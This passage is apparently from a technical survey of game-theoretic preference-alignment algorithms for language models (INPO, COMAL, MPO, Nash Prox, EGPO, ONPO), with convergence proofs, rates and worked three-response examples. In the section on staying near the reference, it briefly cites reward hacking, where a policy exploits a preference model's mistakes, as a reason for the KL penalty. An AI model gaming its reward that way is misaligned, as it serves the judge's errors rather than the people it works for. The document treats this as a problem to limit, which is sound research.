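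When Liu and colleagues ran INPO on the example game, it converged, but not to the minimax policy.

### What the limit gives up

The size of this loss follows from the equilibrium equation. Take logarithms, average over responses from π_τ, and use the fact that a policy wins half the time against itself:

P(y ≻ π_τ) − 1/2 = τ × [log(π_τ(y)/ref(y)) − KL(π_τ ‖ ref)]

A response beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time if training has raised its probability by more than the average amount. The penalty keeps that probability from rising further. Since π_τ(y) is at most one, the response's win rate exceeds 50% by at most τ × ln(1/ref(y)).

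Averaging over the responses of an opponent π′ gives its excess:

τ × [KL(π′ ‖ ref) − KL(π′ ‖ π_τ) − KL(π_τ ‖ ref)]

So an opponent's excess is at most τ times its divergence from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues use an inequality of this form in their convergence proof.

The following table uses (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference policy, which answers b far more often than the minimax policy does. The last column is computed from the linear bound, using the largest step the bound allows.

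| τ | Regularized equilibrium (a, b, c) | Best opponent's win rate | Rounds for a tenfold reduction in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18%, 47%, 34% | 63.3% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 19%, 38%, 43% | 59.4% | 29 |
| 0.1 | 27%, 28%, 45% | 52.9% | 234 |
| 0.03 | 34%, 27%, 40% | 51.2% | about 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 36%, 27%, 37% | 50.5% | about 23,000 |

The best opponent beats the reference 64% of the time, so training with τ = 1 barely improves on the reference. For small τ, the excess is roughly proportional to τ and the number of rounds grows like 1/τ², so halving the excess takes about four times as many rounds. The excess disappears only if the reference is minimax.

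The bound for single responses is weak for text. For the 200-token response in the SPPO example, ln(1/ref(y)) is about 200, so guaranteeing that it wins at most 55% of the time requires τ = 0.00025. The bound for opponents near the reference is more useful. At τ = 0.005, an opponent with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference wins at most 55% of the time.

### When staying near the reference is the goal

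Many developers would not call this a loss. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the preference model may be most accurate on responses like those the reference policy generates, and developers may already know that the reference policy is safe. Zhang and colleagues add that the penalty limits reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the preference model's mistakes.

The formula for the excess supports this argument. When τ is small, only an opponent far from the reference can beat π_τ by a wide margin, and the preference model is least reliable on such opponents. If the preference model is faulty, much of the strength of a policy that is exactly minimax for it might come from those faults.

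The argument is weaker when the reference policy is poor. In the example game, the reference writes c 30% of the time, so the judge would have seen many examples of c. At τ = 0.3, c still beats the equilibrium 59% of the time, so the penalty holds back well-tested improvements as well as doubtful ones.

The τ that suits the developer's trust in the judge may also be too small for stable training, and raising it enough to stabilize training may keep the policy closer to the reference than the developer wants.

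### When the policy is a network

The theorems so far apply to algorithms that update each response's probability directly. Training a network instead changes parameters that many responses share, and the payoff is no longer a concave function of those parameters. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study this case for self-play policy gradients in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They show that the usual estimate of this gradient from a pair of responses is the online IPO gradient, apart from scaling and clipping, so their results apply to both.

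They measure progress by regularized suboptimality, the amount by which the best opponent beats the policy in the regularized game. With exact gradients, it shrinks at a linear rate, down to an error that depends on how well the network can represent policies, provided that

τ × m ≥ G²

Here G limits how far the policy's probabilities can move per unit change in the parameters. The constant m sets how steep the payoff must be when the policy is far from its best response. The proof requires this condition because each update also changes the opponent, and with it the best response. The policy's progress toward the old best response has to exceed the shift to the new one.

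Noise also shifts the target, so the version with sampled comparisons increases its batch size over time. With a single prompt and a separate parameter for each response, reaching suboptimality ε takes on the order of 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The condition is demanding even for a softmax policy with three responses. A direct calculation gives G² = 1/2 and m ≤ τ/3, so τ must be at least about 1.2. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only to an equilibrium very close to the reference, and in the example game the best opponent beats that equilibrium more than 63% of the time.

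Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary or an artifact of their analysis, noting that a similar algorithm doesn't need it when it updates probabilities directly. In their experiments on synthetic games with many contexts, suboptimality rose and fell during training for online IPO and the other baselines. In discussing these experiments, they describe the fluctuations as direct evidence that the condition is necessary.

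That reading is too strong. Linearizing the softmax case shows that, near the equilibrium, sufficiently small exact gradient steps converge for every positive τ. The path spirals inward, and suboptimality can rise during part of a turn even though each turn ends closer to the equilibrium. This uneven progress makes it harder to choose a checkpoint. The calculation does not cover large networks with noisy gradients. Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second anchor.

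### Penalties other than the usual KL

The penalty so far is KL(π ‖ ref), often called reverse KL. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSPO* that Nash-MD's geometric mixture works only with this penalty. Their method, regularized self-play policy optimization (RSPO), keeps sampling from the latest policy and adds a penalty term to SPPO's loss, so developers can use any penalty whose gradient they can estimate.

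They prove last-iterate convergence to the corresponding regularized equilibrium if η is at most τ and the penalty curves at least as strongly as the KL divergence that keeps each update near the latest policy. Reverse KL meets the curvature condition, but forward KL, KL(ref ‖ π), which they also use, generally doesn't. For example, with a uniform reference over three responses, forward KL curves too weakly at the policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). The proof works if τ in the step-size condition is multiplied by the reference's smallest probability, but for text this makes the allowed step size practically zero.

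Forward KL has a better equilibrium by the minimax standard, however. Setting the derivative of the payoff to a constant gives

π(y) = ref(y) × τ / (τ − [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2])

The denominator must be positive, so no response beats this equilibrium by τ or more, no matter how rarely the reference policy produces that response. In the example game at τ = 0.1, the best opponent wins 53.4% of the time, about the same as with reverse KL.

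Reverse and forward KL lead to different equilibria when the reference policy rarely generates a strong response. Suppose one response beats all others 60% of the time, the others tie with each other, and the reference policy generates the strong response once in 10 billion answers. At τ = 0.01, the reverse-KL equilibrium policy gives that response a probability of about two in a million, so it loses to the response 60% of the time. The forward-KL equilibrium policy gives the response a probability of 90%.

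Someone who distrusts the judge on unfamiliar responses would prefer the first result. Forward KL penalizes a policy for dropping responses the reference produces, but does little to stop it from adding new ones. A real run would almost never sample this response, so the 90% describes the equilibrium, not what training would reach. In Tang and colleagues' language-model runs, forward KL shortened responses, while reverse KL improved the raw win rate.

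### A rate that depends only on the cycle

Liu and colleagues' bound uses the same worst-case step size for all preferences, but much of a typical preference matrix can't cause rotation. Suppose the margin of y over y′ is f(y) − f(y′) for some score f. Then y's margin against any opponent is f(y) minus the opponent's average score. A new opponent changes all the margins by the same amount, and normalizing the probabilities cancels this change, so the preferences push the policy the same way in every round.

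Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, turn this into a convergence rate. Let δ be the smallest error, over all choices of scores, in the worst-fitted pair when score differences stand in for the margins. For a three-way cycle, no scores can change the sum of the margins around the loop, and the best they can do is spread it evenly over the three pairs. In the example game, δ is therefore 1.1/3, or about 0.367. (They divide margins by τ, so their measure is δ/τ.)

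Each round of their algorithm has two updates. It first computes the regularized best response to the latest policy, then moves the policy against that opponent, with penalties for leaving both the reference and the latest policy. With the right step size, each round divides the bound on KL(π_τ ‖ π) by

1 + (τ/δ)²

At τ = 0.1, the example game needs 32 rounds for a tenfold reduction. Replacing δ with the largest margin, 0.4, would give 38 rounds, so using δ gains little in a game that is almost entirely cyclic.

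The gain is large when preferences are nearly transitive. For three responses that follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores one unit apart, the margins are 0.23, 0.23 and 0.38. These are not quite differences of scores, but δ is only 0.027. At τ = 0.1, each round divides the bound by 14.6, compared with 1.07 for a rate based on the largest margin.

To get this speed, a developer has to know δ well enough to set the step size. If τ is larger than δ, the algorithm converges even without the penalty for leaving the latest policy. In the example game, that requires τ above 0.367, and at that value the best opponent beats the equilibrium about 60% of the time. If each person's rankings are consistent, the population's δ is at most 0.167 in a three-way cycle, so a smaller τ would be enough.

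Koriyama and Liang also study what the policy learns in the early rounds when δ is small compared with τ. They start at the reference and repeatedly take the regularized best response to the latest policy. To first order in δ/τ, the first round matches ordinary reward training in which each response's reward is its average win rate against the reference. The second round adds the main correction for the cycle, and later rounds make only smaller changes to the policy.

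## COMAL, MPO and Nash Prox: adding or moving a second anchor

With a fixed reference, the policy converges to the wrong equilibrium. With a reference that moves every round, it has the right resting point but spirals away from it. The proximal-point method, which optimization researchers have used since the 1970s, also moves the reference, but only after the policy has settled:

1. Solve the regularized game with the latest policy as the reference.
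2. Make the solution the new reference, and repeat.

Liu and colleagues applied this method to language models with COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm), as did Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) with *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO). Nash Prox, from Tiapkin and colleagues, keeps the original reference throughout the run and adds a second reference that moves.

### A multiplicative-weights round in reverse

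Write η for 1/τ. The solution of the regularized game with π_t as the reference satisfies

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_{t+1}))

Multiplicative weights uses the same formula but measures win rates against the old policy π_t. This update measures them against the new policy. The new policy therefore appears on both sides of the formula, and training has to search for it.

Moving the exponential to the other side gives

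π_t(y) ∝ π_{t+1}(y) × exp(−η × P(y ≻ π_{t+1}))

This is a multiplicative-weights round that starts at the new policy and ends at the old one, in a game with all the judge's preferences reversed. If the minimax policy gives every response positive probability, it is also the minimax policy of the reversed game, because all the responses still tie with it. Every multiplicative-weights round moves away from that policy, so the old policy is farther from it than the new policy is.

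The growth factor is also the reciprocal of the one for multiplicative weights. A small deviation d′ after the step satisfies d′ = d ± iηω × d′, so the step divides the deviation by 1 ∓ iηω. In the example game,

growth factor = 1/√(1 + 0.0436η²)

This is about 0.979 at η = 1 and 0.43 at η = 10. At η = 1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks tenfold in 108 rounds, the same number that multiplicative weights takes to increase it tenfold. Large steps speed up convergence here, whereas they made iterative IPO spiral faster.

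The following table shows exact proximal steps at τ = 0.1, or η = 10.

| Outer round | a | b | c | Best opponent's win rate | KL divergence from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 64% | 0.122 |
| 1 | 27% | 28% | 45% | 52.9% | 0.021 |
| 2 | 36% | 24% | 40% | 52.5% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 38% | 26% | 36% | 50.7% | 0.0008 |

INPO with the same τ would stop at the round 1 policy. The path still rotates around the equilibrium by about 64 degrees per round, so the best opponent's win rate hardly changes in round 2 even though the KL divergence falls by a factor of five.

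### COMAL's algorithm and proof

COMAL's inner loop runs K rounds of regularized multiplicative weights with a fixed reference. For language models, Liu and colleagues use INPO for this loop. The outer loop copies the resulting policy into the reference and starts the inner loop again. After T outer rounds, the algorithm returns the last policy. A developer who already runs INPO only has to add the copying step.

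Their convergence proof starts from the equation for the exact solution. Take its logarithm, average once over the minimax policy π* and once over the new policy, and subtract:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − (1/τ) × (P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2)

The minimax policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the last term never increases the divergence. Each outer round brings the policy closer to π* by at least KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t), the distance it moved in that round. This holds for every positive τ, so a developer can change τ between outer rounds but doesn't have to reduce it towards zero.

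The rest of the argument for last-iterate convergence takes four steps:

1. The total of all the movements KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) is at most the initial divergence from π*, so the movements shrink to zero.
2. The divergence from π* stays bounded, so no response that π* uses can lose all its probability.
3. Some subsequence of the policies converges, and its limit must satisfy the proximal equation with the same policy on both sides. Every response in use then ties with the limit. If that includes all the responses, the limit is a minimax policy.
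4. The divergence from this particular minimax policy never increases either, and it goes to zero along the subsequence. It therefore goes to zero for the whole run.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that some minimax policy gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the initial policy can produce. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild and note that it is much weaker than the one in earlier papers, which assumed that log-ratios stay bounded throughout training. The assumption is still unrealistic for text, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and no sensible minimax policy would include all of them.

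The proof also works under a weaker assumption. Without full support, the limit in step 3 still ties with every response it uses, so it is a minimax policy of the smaller game restricted to those responses. By step 2, π* also uses only those responses. If the smaller game has only one minimax policy, the limit must therefore be π*, and the proof still holds. Games generally have only one minimax policy, although exact ties between responses, such as two paraphrases of an answer, can create more.

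The other assumption is that each inner loop finds the exact equilibrium, which would take infinitely many steps. Liu and colleagues prove a second theorem for approximate solutions, which allows the KL divergence between the exact solution and the approximate one to shrink like 1/t⁴ in outer round t. The inner loop converges at a linear rate, so the number of steps it needs grows only like log t.

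In the example game with the usual starting policy, however, the theorem allows an error of only about 10^−24 in the first outer round. At τ = 0.1, the linear bound for the inner loop guarantees that accuracy only after about 5,300 steps.

Neither theorem gives the number of outer rounds COMAL needs. Liu and colleagues do show how to come within ε of the minimax condition in on the order of 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. But they get this rate by setting τ in proportion to ε and solving one regularized game with a fixed reference.

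### COMAL on the example game

Liu and colleagues ran COMAL from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with τ = 0.1 and an inner step size of 0.3, for 200 outer rounds of 25 inner steps each, or 5,000 steps in total. The equilibrium gap fell to about 10^−11, and the result was the same with exact gradients and with a large number of sampled comparisons. COMAL was the only method they tested that reached the minimax policy.

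The inner loops in this run were far from exact, with about half the distance between the reference and the regularized equilibrium remaining after 25 steps. A direct calculation for small deviations shows how the number of inner steps affects convergence. From here on, η is the step size of the inner loop.

| Inner steps before the reference moves | Growth factor per outer round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.002 |
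| 5 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 1.0002 |
| 11 | 0.997 |
| 25 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| Exact solution | 0.43 |

The policy starts at its own reference, so with one inner step the penalty has no effect and the update is plain multiplicative weights. The penalty acts only once the policy has moved away from the reference. In this game, it takes eleven steps for the penalty's pull to outweigh the outward drift.

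Multiplying the distance by 0.88 each outer round shrinks it by a factor of roughly 10^11 over 200 rounds, which matches the reported gap. The algorithm would have converged much faster for the same total number of steps with 50 inner steps per round and half as many outer rounds.

For small steps, the same calculation gives a simple threshold. The reference has to stay fixed for more than about

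√(3/(ητ))

inner steps, which is 10 for these settings. The strength of the cycle cancels out. With a smaller η the threshold is higher in steps, but the policy covers less ground before reaching it.

This rule is hard to apply to a real training run. In the language-model experiments of Liu and colleagues, ητ was 1/3 and the reference moved every six iterations, after one full pass over the prompts. The formula would put the threshold at three iterations, but their nominal η was at least 10, too large for the small-step calculation and far above the limit in their theorem. In an earlier experiment, they moved the reference when progress stalled, after two passes.

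### MPO's magnet

Wang and colleagues call the reference a magnet. Their inner update, which comes from an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent, is

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ [π_k(y) × ref(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_k))]^(1/(1+ητ))

This is the regularized multiplicative-weights update with a step size of η/(1 + ητ), so in theory MPO and COMAL are the same algorithm with the steps labeled differently. If η is small enough, each inner step divides the bound on the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium by 1 + ητ. At τ = 0.1, η = 0.1 is always small enough, and reducing the bound tenfold takes 232 steps.

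It is hard to tell when a real run has reached the regularized equilibrium, so MPO replaces the magnet with the current policy after a preset number of steps. Wang and colleagues state that the sequence of magnets converges to the equilibrium of the original game, but their proof lets the number of steps between replacements go to infinity. The result can't hold for every finite interval, because replacing the magnet after each step reduces MPO to multiplicative weights, which spirals outward.

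The linear rate that the paper claims for MPO applies only to the inner loop. For the original game, an appendix proves a slower rate, with a duality gap that shrinks like 1/√N after N magnet updates. The proof measures the distance between policies by squared Euclidean distance instead of KL divergence, and it requires the function that generates the distance to be smooth. The function that generates KL divergence is not smooth near zero probability, so the rate is unproven for the KL version that trains language models. If the minimax policy gives every response positive probability, exact proximal steps eventually converge at a linear rate, as the growth factor shows.

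A more important difference from the theory is that MPO's language-model implementation saves memory by using one extra network as both the magnet and the opponent, so the opponent also stays fixed until the magnet moves. The theorem requires an opponent that changes at every step. With both fixed, the inner loop approaches the regularized best response to the magnet, which is one multiplicative-weights round with step size 1/τ. Stopping the inner loop early only makes the step smaller. With exact updates, this version would therefore spiral outward in the example game at every setting. At τ = 0.2, one of the values used in the MPO experiments, the growth factor would be as high as 1.45 per magnet update. This implementation may still improve a language model over a few rounds, as iterative IPO can, but the convergence theorem does not explain the improvement.

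### Nash Prox: two references at once

Nothing in COMAL's objective keeps the policy near the initial model. Tiapkin and colleagues want to keep the fixed reference, and they use the proximal-point method only to make training more stable.

Each outer round of their method solves a game with two penalties. One has weight τ and pulls towards the original reference. The other has weight ρ and pulls towards the previous outer policy π_k. Together they act like a single penalty of weight τ + ρ towards a geometric mixture of the two policies, and the solution satisfies

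π_{k+1}(y) ∝ [ref(y)^τ × π_k(y)^ρ × exp(P(y ≻ π_{k+1}))]^(1/(τ+ρ))

When the policy stops changing, π_k equals π_{k+1}, so ρ drops out and leaves the equation for the regularized equilibrium π_τ. ρ therefore affects the path the policy takes but not its fixed point, which is π_τ rather than the minimax policy.

The extra penalty makes each inner game easier to solve. In the example game with τ = 0.01, regularized multiplicative weights converges near equilibrium only if its step size is below about 0.46. Adding a penalty with ρ = 0.1 raises that limit to about 3.9. If each inner game is solved exactly, an outer round then multiplies a small distance from π_τ by

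ρ/√((τ + ρ)² + ω²)

or about 0.42. A larger ρ would allow even larger inner steps, but each outer round would make less progress.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that, far from equilibrium, each outer round divides the bound on the KL divergence by 1 + τ/(2ρ), down to a floor of 2ε/τ², where ε measures the error in the inner loop's solution to its game. With τ = 0.01, the floor is 20,000ε, so weak regularization requires very accurate inner solutions.

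For trained networks, the main benefit is that self-play policy gradients no longer need a large τ, because ρ can supply the strong regularization their convergence theorem requires. For a softmax policy with three responses, a developer can keep τ = 0.01 and set ρ to about 1.19, although the bound then takes about 550 outer rounds to fall tenfold. The total numbers of updates and comparisons grow with the desired accuracy at the same rates as before.

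### The moving average

The theoretical algorithm replaces its second reference all at once after each inner loop. Nash Prox, the practical version, moves it a little after every gradient step:

new second reference = (1 − κ) × old second reference + κ × current network

The average is over the networks' parameters, and about 1/κ gradient steps correspond to one outer round. Tiapkin and colleagues reduce κ during training, so the second reference follows the policy closely at first and more slowly later. Both responses in each comparison still come from the current policy, and the loss is the online IPO loss plus the second penalty.

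The averaged network is only an anchor that keeps the policy from moving too far, whereas Nash-EMA uses it as the opponent. An anchor doesn't have to behave like a mixture of past policies, so the error from averaging parameters matters less.

### Nash Prox in synthetic games

Tiapkin and colleagues tested the method on a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a context and picks an action. Each context is a random two-by-two matrix that determines the preferences among 100 actions, so every context is a different game. In general, no set of scores can reproduce these preferences. A small neural network takes the matrix as input and outputs a probability for each action. They used a uniform reference, τ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, and trained on 128 random games per batch.

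Averaged over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox achieved lower regularized suboptimality than online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, a method that looks one step ahead. Online DPO diverged, which is not surprising because the regularized equilibrium generally isn't a stationary point of its loss. The comparison with online IPO is the most informative because the second penalty is the main difference between it and Nash Prox.

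Nash Prox's advantage over the baselines may be somewhat overstated. Tiapkin and colleagues tuned the baselines' learning rates, but Nash Prox also has a schedule for κ, and they compared schedules on the same kind of game. The schedule they used did about as well as the best constant κ and was less sensitive to tuning. They also measured how close each policy is to π_τ, not to the minimax policy. The difference is limited here because the reference policy is uniform over 100 actions, which means no opponent can beat π_τ more than 54.6% of the time.

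They also compared the moving average with replacing the second reference all at once every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, and the moving average gave lower suboptimality. This suggests that COMAL might also benefit from moving its reference gradually. But Nash Prox also has a fixed reference that keeps pulling the policy inward. COMAL doesn't, so the spiral returns if its reference follows the policy too closely.

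In a smaller test on rock-paper-scissors with τ = 0.01, Nash Prox and EGPO both followed steadier paths than online IPO. EGPO did better early in training, and Nash Prox did better later. Suboptimality still rose at times for all three methods, even with exact gradients.

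## EGPO and optimistic updates: looking one step ahead

The proximal-point step spirals inward because it uses win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. The new policy doesn't exist yet, so COMAL and MPO use an inner loop to find it. Two older optimization methods estimate it without that loop. Galina Korpelevich's extragradient method (1976) takes a trial step, and Leonid Popov's optimistic method (1980) extrapolates from the last two rounds.

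### A trial step or a forecast

An extragradient round makes two updates from the same starting point:

trial(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ trial))

The trial policy is an ordinary multiplicative-weights step. Training then returns to π_t and steps again using win rates against the trial policy. In the example game, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1, the trial policy is (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). Against the trial policy, a wins 41% of the time, up from 39% against π_t, and b wins 43%, down from 46%. The real step therefore ends at (0.184, 0.470, 0.346), within a percentage point of the trial policy but on the other side of the orbit. The plain step raises the KL divergence from the minimax policy from 0.122 to 0.127, while the extragradient step lowers it to 0.117.

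The optimistic update avoids the second measurement by assuming that win rates will change next round as they did in the last one:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})])

The bracketed term is the latest win rate plus its latest change. If a response's win rate rose from 41% to 43%, the update uses 45%.

Near the minimax policy, a plain round multiplies a small deviation by 1 ± iηω, where ω² is 0.0436 in the example game. An extragradient round multiplies it by 1 ± iηω − η²ω². The extra term points straight at the equilibrium, and it outweighs the outward drift if η is not too large:

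extragradient growth factor = √(1 − η²ω² + η⁴ω⁴)

The optimistic update depends on two past policies, which leads to a quadratic equation. While ηω is at most 1/2, its larger root gives

optimistic growth factor = √((1 + √(1 − 4η²ω²)) / 2)

| Step size η | Plain step | Extragradient | Optimistic | Exact proximal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.002 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
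| 2 | 1.084 | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.923 |
| 3 | 1.180 | 0.873 | 1.122 | 0.847 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.43 |

At η = 1, extragradient needs 108 rounds to bring the policy ten times closer to equilibrium, the same number as the exact proximal step, but it measures win rates twice per round. The optimistic update needs 98 rounds and measures them once per round.

Both methods lose this advantage when steps are large, because the guess is then far from the policy it approximates. In this game, the optimistic update stops converging at a step size of about 2.8 and extragradient at about 4.8. At η = 10, the step size iterative IPO uses with a penalty weight of 0.1, both spiral outward faster than the plain update. A developer who adds a look-ahead to an existing training loop also needs to check how far each round moves the policy.

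### EGPO in the regularized game

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies the trial step to the game with a fixed reference. Both updates in a round start from Nash-MD's opponent, a mixture of π_t and the reference. The trial step multiplies this mixture by the exponential of η times the win rates against π_t, and the real step does the same with win rates against the trial policy. The method simplifies one that Shicong Cen, Yuting Wei and Yuejie Chi published in 2021 for games with two different players.

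With exact win rates and η at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1), where K is the number of responses, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T × KL(π_τ ‖ π_0)

This is a linear rate for the last policy. Liu and colleagues had already shown one for INPO's exact update in the regularized game. EGPO improves the step size. The theorem for the plain update limits η to about 2τ, so its bound shrinks by a fraction of only about τ² per round. EGPO's limit hardly depends on τ, so its bound shrinks by a fraction proportional to τ.

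The same difference appears near equilibrium. With τ = 0.01 and η = 1 in the example game, the plain regularized update has a growth factor of 1.012 and spirals outward, while EGPO's growth factor is 0.969. With τ = 0.1, the plain update converges without the trial step. Its growth factor is 0.923, compared with 0.878 for EGPO, but one EGPO round takes as many measurements as two plain rounds, which together shrink the distance to equilibrium to 0.852 of its size. The trial step is therefore worth the extra measurements only when the penalty is too weak to stop the spiral.

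Simulations by Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. They compared the methods on small random games, using equal step sizes and counting rounds rather than measurements. EGPO's lead was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried, and the plain update did about as well at larger values. Nash-MD also converged quickly, but to a larger gap.

A small τ brings the regularized game's solution close to the minimax policy of the original game. Zhou and colleagues start from a uniform reference, set τ to ε/(4 ln K), and prove that the last policy's duality gap falls below ε within O(1/(ηε)) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Solving one weakly regularized game with the plain update takes O(1/ε²) rounds.

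These conditions don't suit text. A uniform reference over all possible texts produces gibberish, and with so many responses the allowed step size is practically zero. The argument depends on the uniform reference, which bounds how much any response can gain from the penalty, but the dependence of the step size on K looks like an artifact of the proof. A direct calculation shows that ω never exceeds 1/2, however many responses there are. Near equilibrium, exact EGPO steps therefore converge for any η up to 2, provided ητ is at most 1.

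Errors in the estimated win rates add a floor of 4σ² × ln(3K)/τ to the bound, where σ² measures the noise in each estimate. With three responses and τ = 0.1, lowering this floor to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per response for each of the two updates. The noise doesn't slow the linear rate. Weaker regularization raises the floor, so using it requires more accurate estimates as well as more rounds.

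### Replacing the inner fit with one gradient step

The theorems for INPO, SPPO and COMAL mostly assume that each round fits its loss exactly, which a network can't do in a limited number of gradient steps. EGPO avoids this for policies with one adjustable score per response. It draws two responses uniformly at random and compares each with a response from the opponent. Its loss fits the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their comparison outcomes, divided by τ. Zhou and colleagues show that, on average over the samples, one gradient step of the right size on this loss is exactly one EGPO update.

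Uniform sampling gives every response's score the same effective step size, while sampling pairs from the policy would update common responses much more than rare ones. With a real language model, uniform sampling would mostly produce nonsense, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current policy at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. The method then no longer matches the theory exactly, both because of this sampling and because a network's parameters affect many responses at once.

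### ONPO: a forecast from old comparisons

Zhang, Yu and colleagues turn the optimistic update into a training method, ONPO (optimistic Nash policy optimization), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy alongside the one that generates responses. After each batch of comparisons, it fits the IPO loss with the auxiliary policy as the reference, and the result becomes the new auxiliary policy. It then fits the loss to the same comparisons again, with the new auxiliary policy as the reference. This second fit is the forecast, and it produces the policy that generates the next batch of responses. The next round starts from the auxiliary policy, so the forecasts don't accumulate.

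ONPO needs no more comparisons per round than iterative IPO, but it needs about twice as much training. It has no fixed reference, so it optimizes directly for the minimax policy.

For the average of all rounds, forecasting improves the rate from 1/√T to 1/T. The reason is a regret bound that Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues proved in 2015. Let v_t be the sum of the absolute changes in all the response probabilities in round t, and w_t the largest change in any win rate. If the run starts from an even mixture,

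Regret(T) ≤ ln K/η + η × (sum of w_t²) − (1/(4η)) × (sum of v_t²)

The middle term is the regret added by wrong forecasts. In self-play, the forecast is wrong only because the policy moved, and w_t is at most v_t/2. The last term therefore cancels the middle one whenever η is at most 1, except for a small amount of regret from the first round, which has no earlier measurement. Total regret stays below a constant however long the run lasts, so the average policy's excess shrinks like 1/T. With three responses and η = 1/2, guaranteeing an excess of at most one percentage point takes about 230 rounds, compared with 5,500 for plain multiplicative weights.

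Zhang and colleagues state the bound on the duality gap as 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. This can't be right for large D. Suppose one of two responses always wins, and the starting policy gives it a probability of e^−100, so that D is 100. With their step size of 1/2, the winner's log-odds rise by 1/4 per round and take 400 rounds to reach zero. After 200 rounds, the average policy still almost always gives the loser, so its gap is about 1, but the stated bound is 0.2. The regret argument gives 4D/T, consistent with the example. For the 200-token response in the SPPO example, with D = 200, reducing the excess to one percentage point takes 40,000 rounds, down from a million.

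ONPO also has a guarantee for its last policy. If the game has only one minimax policy and η is at most 1/8, the last policy's KL divergence from it shrinks by a constant factor each round. Zhang and colleagues take this result from a 2020 analysis by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues, in which the factor depends on the game and can be extremely close to 1.

### Linear convergence after a burn-in

With exact fits, ONPO is the same algorithm as optimistic multiplicative weights. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper theorem for it in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. After a burn-in period, the last policy converges at a linear rate if some minimax policy gives every response positive probability and η times the largest margin in the preference matrix is less than 1/2. The example game meets both conditions for any η below 1.25. If a game has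 more than one minimax policy, the limit is the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence.

During the burn-in, the policy can become concentrated on a few responses that nearly tie among themselves. Progress is then slow until a response outside this group that beats the current policy grows back from a tiny probability. This takes roughly the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by η times the response's margin. The delay is limited if the minimax policy has full support. If it gives each response a probability of at least p, then any policy within KL divergence D of it must give each response a probability of at least exp(−(D + ln K)/p). The divergence hardly rises during the run, so no response becomes rarer than this. The bound does not apply to responses that the minimax policy never uses.

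With everything else fixed, the guaranteed rate is proportional to p³ and the main bound on the burn-in grows like 1/p⁶. If the rarest response in the minimax policy becomes ten times rarer, the guaranteed rate falls by a factor of a thousand and the burn-in bound rises by a factor of a million. These bounds are still a large improvement on the analysis by Wei and colleagues, where the dependence is exponential in ln K/p. Chen, Zhou and colleagues think neither of their bounds is tight.

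The full-support assumption is as unrealistic for text here as in COMAL's theorem, because it requires even an empty answer to tie with the minimax policy. Adding one bad response to the example game that loses to each of a, b and c 90% of the time breaks the assumption.

The algorithm still works in that enlarged game. Near equilibrium with η = 1, the bad response's probability falls by a third per round, and the other three converge with the same growth factor as before, 0.977. ONPO's theorem covers this case because the game has a unique minimax policy. For text, uniqueness is the more plausible of the two assumptions, but the theorem's rate is useless because ln K is in the thousands for responses of a few hundred tokens.

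Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with 10 and 100 responses, most of which they built to have a full-support minimax policy. When the policy had one score per response, the duality gap shrank at a linear rate in every game. The regularized methods stalled at a level set by τ = 0.001. With a neural network as the policy, optimistic multiplicative weights still did best.

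ONPO, SPPO and MPO failed to converge in these experiments even after an extensive search over settings. ONPO's exact update is identical to the winning method's, so the algorithm itself can't be the reason it failed. Chen, Zhou and colleagues implemented the two differently. They trained their own method with single gradient steps, as in EGPO, but approximated each of ONPO's inner fits with ten steps, which they suggest was too few. They did not have the resources to try their method on a language model.

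### Why there is no rate for all games

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) prove a seemingly opposite result in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. For optimistic multiplicative weights with a constant step size, a bound on the last policy's duality gap that depends only on the number of rounds and the size of the game cannot go to zero as the number of rounds grows, even when each player has only two options.

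Their example has two players with different roles. The row player picks a row and pays the column player the amount in the table, where δ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

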